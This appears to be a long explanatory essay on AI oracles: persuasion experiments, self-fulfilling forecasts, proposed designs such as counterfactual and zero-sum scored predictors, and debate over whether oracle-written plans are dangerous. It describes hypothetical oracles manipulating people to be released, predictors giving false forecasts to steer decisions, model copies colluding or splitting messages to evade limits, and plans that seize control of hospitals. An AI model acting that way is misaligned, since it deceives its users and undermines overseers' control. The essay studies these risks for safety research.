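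About two-thirds of schools logged on regularly, so staff did look at the scores. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm guidelines for acting on them and kept no systematic record of what schools did. A randomized trial of similar systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or low grades.

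A more capable predictor would probably not have done much better in Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the state could have chosen which students to help just as effectively by looking only at their schools and districts. The schools had too few ways to help them, and a more accurate forecast would not have changed that.

### How far can a chatbot move people?

An oracle that answers in prose can give reasons as well as a number, and researchers have measured how much a language model's arguments change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations took about nine minutes and moved people's agreement with a policy by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate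 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points. One month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Reading a 200-word message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of having a conversation, so removing the back-and-forth would weaken an oracle's influence without ending it. Bigger models were modestly more persuasive, with a fitted curve predicting a gain of 1.6 points from ten times as much training computation. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

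People changed their opinions even when much of what they heard was false. In fact-checks, 19% of the models' claims were rated inaccurate overall, and nearly 30% in the most persuasive setups. This is the best evidence these experiments provide on how often people follow wrong AI advice, but it is weak. People lose nothing by holding a wrong opinion on transport policy, while someone about to take a drug or move their savings has a reason to check. People could act on an oracle's mistakes much less often, or more often if they can't check.

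AI models are now more persuasive than the best human debaters, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in experiments with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after choosing their topics and doing eight hours of paid research. AI moved them by 4.6 points more. But when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and messages of about 50 words, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of its advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver. Limiting the length of an oracle's answers would therefore reduce its influence, but only to about the level of a champion debater.

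In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models encourage 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so changes in opinion were a poor guide to what people did. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which means the AI mostly got people to act on views they already held. Signing a petition is also easy, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

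Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One open argument with a chatbot moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The open argument shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted it by about one point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

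The quiet version had few chances to persuade people, since basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open argument, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained case. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

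An oracle differs because its users have asked for the answer and want it, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to give it. In that respect the open argument is the better comparison, although an oracle that returns only a probability doesn't argue for it.

In all the chatbot experiments, researchers told the model which way to move people's opinions. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to testing a system that selects answers for their effects. The researchers deliberately added a second model that sometimes scored a dozen or more draft replies and sent the one it predicted would change the reader's mind most. This made two open models, one small and one large, about 2.3 points more persuasive on average, and leading commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive. No study of doctors, voters, schools or chatbot users described here shows a system choosing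 its answers to steer events, and none rewarded a system for making its own forecasts come true.

### How steep is the slope?

The slope can be very steep where one decision-maker controls the outcome and follows a cut-off. In the radiotherapy example, raising the forecast for a patient with a fast-growing tumour from 49% to 51% would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 40%, an average slope of 10. If the hospital lowers its cut-off to 30%, forecasts of 20% and 40% both become self-consistent. A patient with a 40% forecast is treated and has a 40% chance of survival, while an identical patient with a 20% forecast goes untreated and has a 20% chance. Two hospitals could therefore use models that give different forecasts for the same patients, with both models being accurate.

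The slope is usually well below one when many people each have a little influence. It was 0.17 in the turnout game, and is probably lower for the election result. The chatbot experiments don't measure a slope, because nobody varied an announced probability and then checked whether the event happened. They do suggest that one conversation can change the opinions of a minority of people on a question they don't feel strongly about, and that most of the change fades within a month.

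A more trusted system would presumably have more influence, but the evidence for this is weak. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the quiet arguments moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The case for worrying about scale is stronger, because small shifts in the same direction add up. Suppose polls put support for a referendum at 49.5%, and the result usually lands within about a point of the polls (a standard deviation of one point). The referendum then has a 31% chance of passing. If an oracle that everybody consults raises support by one point, the chance rises to 69%. If people instead consulted many independent advisers, some would raise support and others would lower it, so much of the effect would cancel out.

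Wide use of a predictive model also makes its mistakes harder to find. If one hospital stops treating a group of patients because of a bad forecast, doctors can compare its results with those of hospitals that still treat them. But if every hospital uses the same model and cut-off, doctors have no such hospitals to compare with.

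## Can an oracle be built with no stake in the effects of its answers?

Designers can't stop people from acting on an oracle's answers without making it useless, but they may be able to ensure that the oracle gains nothing from how people act. One proposed design reduces the oracle's influence by limiting it to a short list of answers. The others mostly leave its influence intact and try to remove its reason to use it.

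### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes its reward, and could earn the highest reward available by giving an answer that leads people to release it. Such an oracle would give that answer. Its operators could switch it off before anyone reads what it wrote, but then it would have no reason to answer well.

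Their counterfactual oracle gets around this with a lottery. In a small, random share of cases, called erasures, nobody ever sees the answer. An automated system waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

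Suppose the founder from the earlier example asks such an oracle about her start-up, which has a 40% chance of succeeding if nobody hears a forecast. The oracle writes "40%" and the lottery selects an erasure. The answer goes into a sealed file, and a program later checks whether the company succeeded. The expected squared error is 0.24. If investors had read an answer of "100%", the company's chance would have risen to 95%. But they don't read the answer after an erasure, so the chance stays at 40% and writing "100%" would have given an expected error of 0.6. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero whatever it wrote. So its best answer is 40%, and it gains nothing from influencing investors.

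But that answer is wrong once people read it, because a forecast of 40% lowers the chance to 31%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. They trained a small neural network on the erased cases alone. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when people read the forecast, because an accurate counterfactual forecast is then always too low.

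Heitzig objects to the whole approach for this reason. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so a forecast that assumes she never learns it is about the wrong situation. This hardly matters for the weather or the properties of a molecule, but it matters a great deal for bank runs and wars, where a forecast can change the outcome most.

The training is also slow. If the lottery erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, and its operators have to go without that answer however urgent it is. They also need a real outcome to score the erased answer against. If a hospital asks whether a drug works and the answer is erased, it must still test the drug without having seen the answer.

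The hospital can't simply ask again, either. If the oracle expects its operators to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, it will predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Hudson and Treutlein think operators would probably ask again in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question or splitting it into parts. The training signal would then come from a world that the oracle's answers on the topic had influenced.

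The scoring also doesn't guarantee that the trained system cares only about its score. Hudson and Treutlein compare a counterfactual oracle to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person may choose an answer that impresses their friends in the real world, even though the question is about a fictional one.

### Limiting the oracle to a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". People read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next.

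For example, the list might contain ten companies, and the question might be whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle names one, people trade on its choice, and at the end of the week it receives

R = (10 − r)/9,

where r is the company's rank. Naming the best performer earns 1, the third-best earns 0.78 and the worst earns 0. The episode then ends. This matters because an oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

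This oracle still has an incentive to influence the outcome. If investors buy whatever it names, it does best by naming the company whose shares will rise most once it is named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle announces it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

They also suggest using the design for questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. The funder would pay for the oracle's choice and for a random project from the same list, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. This is useful, but training would then select answers for their effects, which makes the system an agent with very few possible actions.

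A short list of allowed answers limits how much an oracle can tell people. This helps against the danger that Armstrong and O'Rourke model, the oracle's escape, because a single word probably wouldn't persuade anyone to release it. The list offers much less protection when the question itself has high stakes. A government that asks whether a radar signal is an incoming missile could start a war because of one wrong "yes".

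### Two predictors with opposed scores

A forecast changes an outcome through what people do in response, so a decision-maker could ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the predictor gives a single number for these patients, it scores best by forecasting exactly 70%. That is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of them die.

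Now suppose the hospital asks for the risk with extra care and the risk without it, then chooses the option with the lower predicted risk. An honest predictor reports 20% with care and 90% without. The patients get the care, and the expected squared error is 0.16. But if the predictor reports a 95% risk with care, the hospital withholds it. The 90% forecast for patients without care is correct, and its expected squared error is only 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 95% forecast was false, because no patient received the extra care.

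Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a single predictor always poses this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Designers could instead reward good outcomes, but they would then have to specify what counts as good, which oracles were partly meant to let them avoid.

Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. For each treatment, the hospital believes the more favorable forecast. If predictor A lies about the extra care and B is honest, the hospital believes B and gives the care. A's expected error is 0.72 and B's is 0.16, so A loses 0.56 points and B gains them.

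Even if A could get the hospital to withhold the care, it would gain nothing, because both predictors would be forecasting the same, more predictable deaths. Each would have an expected error of 0.09, so the difference would be zero. If both lied about the care, either one could win points by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither predictor can do better by changing its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives an honest forecast for it.

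An earlier version of the paper, Hudson (2024), also proves that no other kind of scoring rule achieves this if it treats all outcomes alike, so these incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. It describes experiments in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where Hudson deliberately rewarded predictors during training for influencing the decision. Under ordinary training, their forecasts became very accurate for the actions that the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply, and the decisions stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and decisions both kept improving.

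In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Training them against slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster than training them where their forecasts had no influence.

The proofs assume that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. If B had no information and always announced 50%, its expected error would be 0.25 whatever the hospital did. Subtracting this constant wouldn't change A's incentives, so A would again score better by making outcomes predictable. Drawing both forecasts from one model helps keep their information similar, but the theory doesn't yet cover predictors with different information.

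The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes. If the oracle predicts a disappointing meal, the professor may order something cheap and be disappointed. Finer lists reduce this problem, and a user can search a million options in about twenty rounds by repeatedly halving them. But the method works poorly when other people react to the forecast. A bank's manager can ask what will happen if the bank raises its interest rates, but can't choose what depositors do when they see the answer.

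### Training without feedback from deployment

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to design training so that it never rewards the predictor for steering events. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its developers may not reward it, adjust it or choose between saved versions of it based on the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of its advice, as well as the outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which kept the programs that scored best on data they had influenced.

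Developers may later add the observed effects of an oracle's answers to its training records and train a new predictor on them, but they would have to be careful about why they did so. If a company kept retraining until it got a predictor whose published forecasts had good results, the company itself would be selecting predictors for the effects of their forecasts.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because the design treats each published answer as an intervention, as if somebody had simply typed it on the screen. Normally an oracle's answer is also evidence about what it has seen. If it announces that the start-up has a 90% chance of success, people may infer that the company's accounts look good. A "90%" that somebody had simply typed could also change the future, but it would provide no information about the accounts.

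The predictor can then estimate the start-up's chance for any number the oracle might display. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy cases, in which a forecast affects its own outcome, to the training records. This partly answers Hudson and Treutlein's worry that the oracle's behaviour is undetermined because historical records contain no such cases.

A scaffold then searches for self-consistent numbers, which for the founder are 10%, 80% and 90%. It has to choose among them by explicit, audited rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no number is self-consistent, it can display the one that comes closest.

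Even that fallback can have serious consequences. In the earlier example of a concert crush, a forecast just below 50% leaves the true chance of a crush at 80%, while a forecast of 50% brings extra police and reduces it to 10%. The lower forecast is off by about 30 percentage points and the higher one by 40. An oracle that minimizes error would therefore give the lower forecast, leaving the crowd without extra police, whereas one that minimizes predicted harm would forecast 50%.

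The scaffold also includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with saying nothing. Suppose the designers specify the start-up's failure as the harm. The odds of failure are 1.5 to 1 if the oracle says nothing and 9 to 1 if it announces 10%, so a strict guardrail would block that answer. Announcing 90% lowers the odds of failure, so the guardrail would let it through. The system as a whole steers the outcome here, but by rules that people wrote and can inspect.

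Withholding an answer can also influence people. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious option, and note that situations where it carries risks need a separate analysis. There may be many such situations, because users can learn how the guardrail works. If investors know that it blocks discouraging forecasts, they can guess that a missing forecast was discouraging, and the start-up's chance may then fall well below 40%.

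Verifying that training is neutral about consequences is also hard. Bengio and colleagues define neutrality as a symmetry: swapping two futures that are equally likely under the predictor's starting assumptions should make no difference to training. They give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time, where announcing any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that probability correct. A predictor could announce 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. These forecasts would all be correct, and they would drive the number towards 10.

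A predictor with the required symmetry can't drive the number to 10 from both sides of zero, because if it pushes the number right at 5, it must push it left at −5. But it could drive the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the symmetry is difficult to test from a system's answers alone.

The paper sets out requirements for such a system but doesn't report building one. Developers would have to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee that the predictor has no goals, although the paper gives a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

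### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig would rather have the oracle report a set of probabilities than have the scaffold choose between self-consistent answers. The oracle would follow a fixed rule that leaves it nothing to decide.

Someone who receives a set may focus on only part of it. A founder told "between 10% and 30%" might plan for 10%. Let f(C′) be the true chance of success if people act as though the oracle had reported C′. Heitzig calls a set C strongly self-consistent if

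C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including none of it}.

Whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability is also in the set, so no reading of the answer can make it wrong. The condition also requires every number in the set to result from some way of reading it, which prevents padding. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets the condition. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a set exists, because adding numbers to a set never removes any of the ways people might react.

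To apply this to the start-up, Heitzig assumes that uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls the company's chance back towards 40%. If the set's midpoint is m and its width is w, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

where g is the reaction function for a single number. The calculation starts with no answer, which gives a 40% chance, so 40% goes into the set. Announcing 40% gives 31%, so 31% goes in too. Announcing 31% gives 23%, while announcing "31% or 40%" gives 27%, and both of these go in. The process continues until it adds nothing new.

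The final set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out the two optimistic answers, 80% and 90%. The process starts at 40%, which is below the tipping point at 80%, so it only ever moves down. The set has a midpoint of 0.25 and a width of 0.3, and g(0.25) is about 0.185. Announcing it therefore gives the company a chance of

0.82 × 0.185 + 0.18 × 0.4 ≈ 0.22.

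The oracle made no choice, but its answer cut the company's chance from 40% to 22%.

Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule, which requires the set to include every self-consistent single answer. The founder then hears "10% to 90%", and the company's chance is about 41%, almost the same as if the oracle had said nothing. This answer does her very little harm but gives her very little information. Designers would have to choose a rule in advance, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

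Both rules need an estimate of how people would react to every possible set, but only the estimate for the set the oracle reports is ever tested. The other estimates could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

### Could separate oracles work together?

These designs are easiest to defend when one oracle answers one question, but people would probably use many oracles and ask them many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how this could defeat a limit on the length of answers. Suppose designers believe that any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. If the designers can't check either half separately, each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades people to release both oracles.

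Oracles can also undermine each other's safeguards without colluding. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its own answer, but expects people to read the other's.

If two such oracles forecast the start-up's chances, each taking the other's answer into account, their forecasts would fall from 40% to 10%, just as a single oracle's forecast does when it keeps correcting itself. Hiding each oracle's answer during training was supposed to prevent this.

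Designers could try to train each oracle to predict a world where no oracles exist. But people in that world would still want answers and might build an oracle to get them. If they couldn't, their world might be too different from ours for the predictions to be useful. Designers also can't run training episodes in such a world.

Hudson and Treutlein also worry that copies of a model could cooperate without communicating. Because the copies reason alike, each might give a slightly worse answer that makes the world more predictable, expecting the others to do the same. Even a copy that cared only about its own score could benefit, because the others' answers would make its question easier. Models would gain nothing from cooperating during training, so a model inclined to cooperate would look the same as one that wasn't. The argument is speculative and depends on the model treating its own choice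 as evidence about what its copies will do.

Zero-sum scoring gives two predictors no reason to collude for points, since whatever one gains the other loses, but it wouldn't stop them from cooperating towards another goal they shared. Bengio and colleagues make long-term schemes harder by giving their predictor no memory between questions. Their safety argument covers only a single predictor, and they leave interactions between several to future work.

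### How much influence is left?

The founder's question shows how much an oracle can affect people even when it has no reason to.

| Design | What the founder hears | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No oracle | Nothing | 40% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 40% | 31% |
| Consequence-invariant predictor, with a scaffold that minimizes the risk of failure | 90% | 90% |
| Heitzig's smallest set | 10% to 26%, and some values up to 40% | 22% |
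| Heitzig's even-handed set | 10% to 90% | 41% |

If the designs work as intended, none of these predictors gains anything from whether the company succeeds or fails. Yet the company's chance of succeeding ranges from 22% to 90%, depending on which design its founder consults.

An oracle has less influence only if people learn less from it, because its answers are short or vague or because it withholds them. Even then, a one-word answer or a refusal that reveals something can matter. Counterfactual scoring, zero-sum scoring and consequence-invariant training remove the oracle's incentive to steer people, but not its influence. Removing the incentive is still valuable, because a system that steers could get better at it as it became more capable, and could use many answers to pursue the same goal. Without steering, the harms from different answers are less likely to add up, unless many people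 rely on the same mistaken forecast.

The founder does best with a scaffold that takes the consequences into account, but only because its designers decided that failure was the harm to avoid. Hudson and Treutlein point out that picking whichever self-consistent answer is best for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values. A rule that ignores consequences avoids that problem but provides no way to distinguish a good self-fulfilling prophecy from a bad one.

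## Can an answer be dangerous because it is a plan?

An answer can be dangerous if it is a plan that people carry out without understanding what it will do. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle how to cure cancer, and the oracle prints a thousand pages of instructions that would work. Some researchers think following them would probably be catastrophic, even if the oracle has no goals and gains nothing from what the hospital does. If they are right, removing an oracle's incentive to steer people is not enough to make it safe.

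### The random-plan argument

Rob Bensinger argues that a plan can be dangerous in itself in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2023. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

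Raymond Arnold and John Wentworth, two writers on LessWrong, discuss an oracle that people ask for a cancer cure in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Put together, the two versions of the argument have five premises:

1. The goal is so hard that a successful plan must take people well beyond what they can do now.
2. Most plans that would achieve such a goal gather knowledge and resources and remove obstacles, because these steps help with almost any hard goal.
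3. People need some of those resources, such as food, water and sunlight, and people may also be obstacles. Human values are complicated, so a plan that someone selects only for success is unlikely to respect them.
4. An oracle that looks for a successful plan will therefore probably return a dangerous one.
5. Carrying out a plan has the same effects whoever wrote it.

The second premise is instrumental convergence, applied to plans instead of agents. Karnofsky had hoped that this thesis wouldn't apply to a tool without goals, but Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the task itself, so taking away the system's goals wouldn't remove it.

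The last premise is hard to dispute, since a poison is just as deadly whoever recommends it. Critics mostly doubt that dangerous plans outnumber harmless ones, and that an oracle would be more likely to pick a dangerous plan if they did.

### Which plans would an oracle write?

As a commenter on the dialogue pointed out, if there are infinitely many possible plans, "most plans" means nothing until someone chooses a weighting that specifies how likely each plan is to come up. Bensinger weights plans by length but gives no formula. A common choice is to halve a plan's weight for every extra binary digit, so a plan of L binary digits has weight 2⁻ᴸ.

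If 100 binary digits of instructions for first seizing the world's hospitals are added to a harmless plan that would cure cancer, the longer plan has 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so almost all of them would have to be working instructions for seizing hospitals before the longer plans together weighed as much as the original. With this weighting, dangerous plans outweigh harmless ones only if the harmless plans that succeed are much longer or very rare.

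A plan for a very hard goal could be much shorter if it delegates the work to an AI instead of listing every step. For example, "Build a powerful AI and tell it to cure cancer" is short, while a list of everything the AI would go on to do might be extremely long. Another commenter suggested that hard problems may be exactly the ones where this difference in length is large.

How the oracle chooses a plan also matters. Bensinger imagines drawing a successful plan at random, whereas Arnold and Wentworth imagine a list of plans ranked by how likely they are to work. Suppose one plan has a 95% chance of curing cancer, and a second version, which also takes control of the hospitals so that nobody can interfere, has a 97% chance. An oracle that returns the plan most likely to work will choose the second. An oracle that stops at the first plan with at least a 90% chance could return either.

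An oracle that searches for the surest plan can return an odd one, even in chess. In one commenter's example, a player asks how to beat a grandmaster, and the oracle might tell the player to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realizes that the player knows about his affair and loses on purpose. An oracle that could only return legal chess moves could not suggest this plan.

The form of the answer can make a plan safer in medicine too. If an AI asked for a cancer cure has to answer with a chemical mixture to inject into patients, a mixture of tiny robots that take over the world and then research a cure would technically count, but it would need vastly more coordinated parts than a drug. A commenter who made this point thought a bad mixture would more likely kill both the cancer and the patient. If the answer is instead a program to run on a server, the program has to gain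 some influence over the world before it can treat anybody, and gaining more is then a small step.

Operators could go further and have the oracle test every arrangement of 100 atoms in a simulated vacuum. No molecule would score well by manipulating people, because the simulation has no people in it. This search might find useful chemistry, but it can't run a clinical trial or organize a vaccination campaign. The restriction makes dangerous plans rarer, but it also rules out many useful ones.

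Trained systems don't draw plans at random from all possible plans. A language model trained on human text, for example, mostly proposes the kinds of things people propose. Bensinger still expects machine learning to produce systems that behave more like randomly drawn plans than like a civilization of brilliant humans. People's shared values and ways of thinking come from a lot of machinery in the human brain, which he doesn't expect AI systems to have. He concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation.

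Bensinger also argues that a system can imitate people very well without resembling them inside, just as a weather model doesn't resemble a cloud. This is true, but the argument about plans concerns what the oracle writes, not how it works inside. If it accurately predicts what a team of cancer specialists would propose, its answer should be about as dangerous as their real proposals. Problems arise when operators want something the specialists could not have thought of and start rewarding the system for plans that succeed. Its plans are then less likely to resemble human ones. How quickly they would change depends on the training, so no one can work it out by counting possible plans.

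### Why a complete plan may be too long to write

Suppose the hospital's plan calls for twelve experiments, each with ten possible results, and the best next step depends on everything found so far. A complete written plan would need to cover

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10¹²

sequences of results. Anyone reading one sequence per second would need about 32,000 years. The hospital will only ever see one of these sequences, but nobody knows in advance which one.

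Nate Soares of MIRI made this point in a comment on the dialogue. Surprising results often require a scientist to rethink the whole problem, so a complete plan would have to include the rethinking for results that never occur. He argued that an oracle faced with a large, chaotic problem can do one of four things:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It returns a plan that involves running a reasoner, meaning something that takes in observations and decides what to do next.
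- It asks for observations as they come in, and each time returns only the next action, which people probably won't understand.

An oracle that finds nothing or runs out of time is, in his words, "about as useful as a rock". If the plan contains a reasoner, people have to make sure the reasoner is safe, and calling the original system an oracle doesn't help them do that. If they consult the oracle at every step, the oracle does the reasoner's job.

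Soares also doubted that the oracle would provide a clean design for a safe reasoner. He expected AI to be able to do dangerous things by messier methods before it understood how to build transparent minds.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks for a task like curing cancer, because a short rule can sometimes cover an enormous number of sequences. Doctors testing the safety of a new cancer drug often start by giving three patients a low dose. They raise the dose if nobody has a serious reaction, treat three more patients if one does, and stop if two or more do. This rule covers every possible sequence of reactions in a few lines, and it isn't a mind. Soares agreed that plans can be compressed to some degree without a full reasoner, and he thought it plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer.

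Soares was mostly concerned with what he and Yudkowsky call pivotal acts, single achievements big enough to remove the danger posed by other AI systems. He knew of none that seemed easy enough to achieve by following a plan written in advance.

The reasoner in a plan can also be a person. Hospitals already follow plans like "Run these experiments and let the cancer specialists decide what to do next," which don't require aligning a new AI. The specialists may still be too slow, or unable to interpret what they find, but the oracle could save them years by choosing good first experiments.

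### Could an oracle write a book that beats a chess champion?

Commenters on the dialogue tested Soares's argument with a smaller problem. They asked whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion. The beginner could read the book before the game but couldn't consult the oracle during it.

One idea was to fill the book with forcing lines, sequences in which the opponent nearly always makes the expected reply. Suppose the book gives a winning line of forty moves and Carlsen plays the expected reply 98% of the time. The whole line then holds together with probability

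0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

For the plan to work 90% of the time, each reply would have to be about 99.7% predictable. Real openings are far less predictable than that. The commenter searched game records for a forcing opening and found one whose first six replies were 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% predictable. The chance of predicting all six is about 20%, and the resulting position slightly favoured Carlsen's side.

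The book could include several lines, but each would have to be both winning and predictable, and Carlsen could avoid them by playing something unusual. A commenter who had been more hopeful conceded that forcing lines wouldn't work. It remained unclear how much a perfect book could teach the beginner about chess in general, perhaps through new concepts that make good moves easier to see. The beginner would then have to do the reasoning, and probably not well enough to beat Carlsen.

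People run experiments because they don't know the results, so the results are hard to predict even though cancer, unlike an opponent, doesn't try to thwart a plan. If an oracle had an 80% chance of guessing each of the twelve results correctly, a plan that covered only its best guesses would match all twelve about 7% of the time. With a 98% chance for each, the plan would match 78% of the time, but then the hospital could probably skip most of the experiments. An oracle can write a full plan to the extent that it already knows what will happen, so better predictors could write longer ones.

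### Can people screen plans they could not have written?

In the dialogue, Arnold imagines an optimistic researcher who inspects the oracle's plans and rejects the unfriendly ones. Arnold doubts this would work, because the researcher might not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one.

The commenters argued about the number of plans. If one plan in 100 million is good and it takes ten hours to judge a plan, a single reader would need more than 100,000 years to find a good one. Developers can avoid this search by asking people to compare plans, training a model to imitate those judgements, and then training the oracle to write plans that the model prefers. In an earlier experiment, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in roughly this way. People only had to say which of two attempts looked more like a backflip,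 so the robot could improve before it managed one.

The commenter who defended this method thought that the rarity of good plans was an engineering problem. A sceptic replied that success is often easy to recognize but hard to train for. Anyone can tell whether a self-driving car has had an accident, but that hasn't made it easy to build cars that never have one.

Training on human approval also doesn't help if people approve harmful plans. When harmless plans are rare, even a tiny error rate can let through more harmful plans than harmless ones. Suppose 100 million plans would cure cancer, only one of them is harmless, and people wrongly approve one harmful plan in a million. They will approve about 100 harmful plans along with the harmless one.

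A second, independent team with the same error rate would almost certainly catch all 100 harmful plans. But if the second team shares the first team's blind spots and catches only half of what it missed, 50 would remain. If half of all successful plans were harmless, though, the first team alone would approve only one harmful plan for every million harmless ones. So how good the screening must be depends on the same disputed weighting as the rest of the argument.

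In a written exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed an AI that states plans without executing them. He thought such an AI would have to be more intelligent to be deadly than one that carries out its own plans, because a plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people executing it didn't realize where it was leading. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this higher threshold would hold off disaster until AI was capable enough to help people end the danger.

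Yudkowsky thought an AI that only produced plans would not be significantly safer if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world. He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines. People might receive megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and nobody could check what all the instructions were for. He suspected that optimists imagine the AI designing such machines when asked how powerful it is, but imagine it giving a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it is.

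Yudkowsky is right that people can't safely approve instructions they can't understand or test. But Shah's claim was about less capable AI systems, whose instructions people can still understand or test, and those systems could do a lot of useful work. Specialists can often understand why a drug should work even if they could never have found the molecule themselves, and they can test it on cells, animals and a few volunteers before giving it to everyone. They could also reject any plan that they can't break into steps they can check in this way.

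A predictor could help by estimating the harm from each step of the plan, which is how Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is meant to work. But if the model that wrote the plan also does this second screening, it might miss the same harms both times.

Careful screening also helps only if people want to do it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose earlier debate with Yudkowsky prompted the exchange, declined to endorse the idea that people will carry out plans that save the world but not plans that destroy it. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use AI for things that could be that destructive.

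### Is following a plan the same as obeying an agent?

Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the Scientist AI proposal, rejects the claim that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. What worries him about powerful agents is that they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. What an agent writes therefore depends on how people will respond. An oracle is supposed to choose its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on their response. (He sets aside self-fulfilling predictions.)

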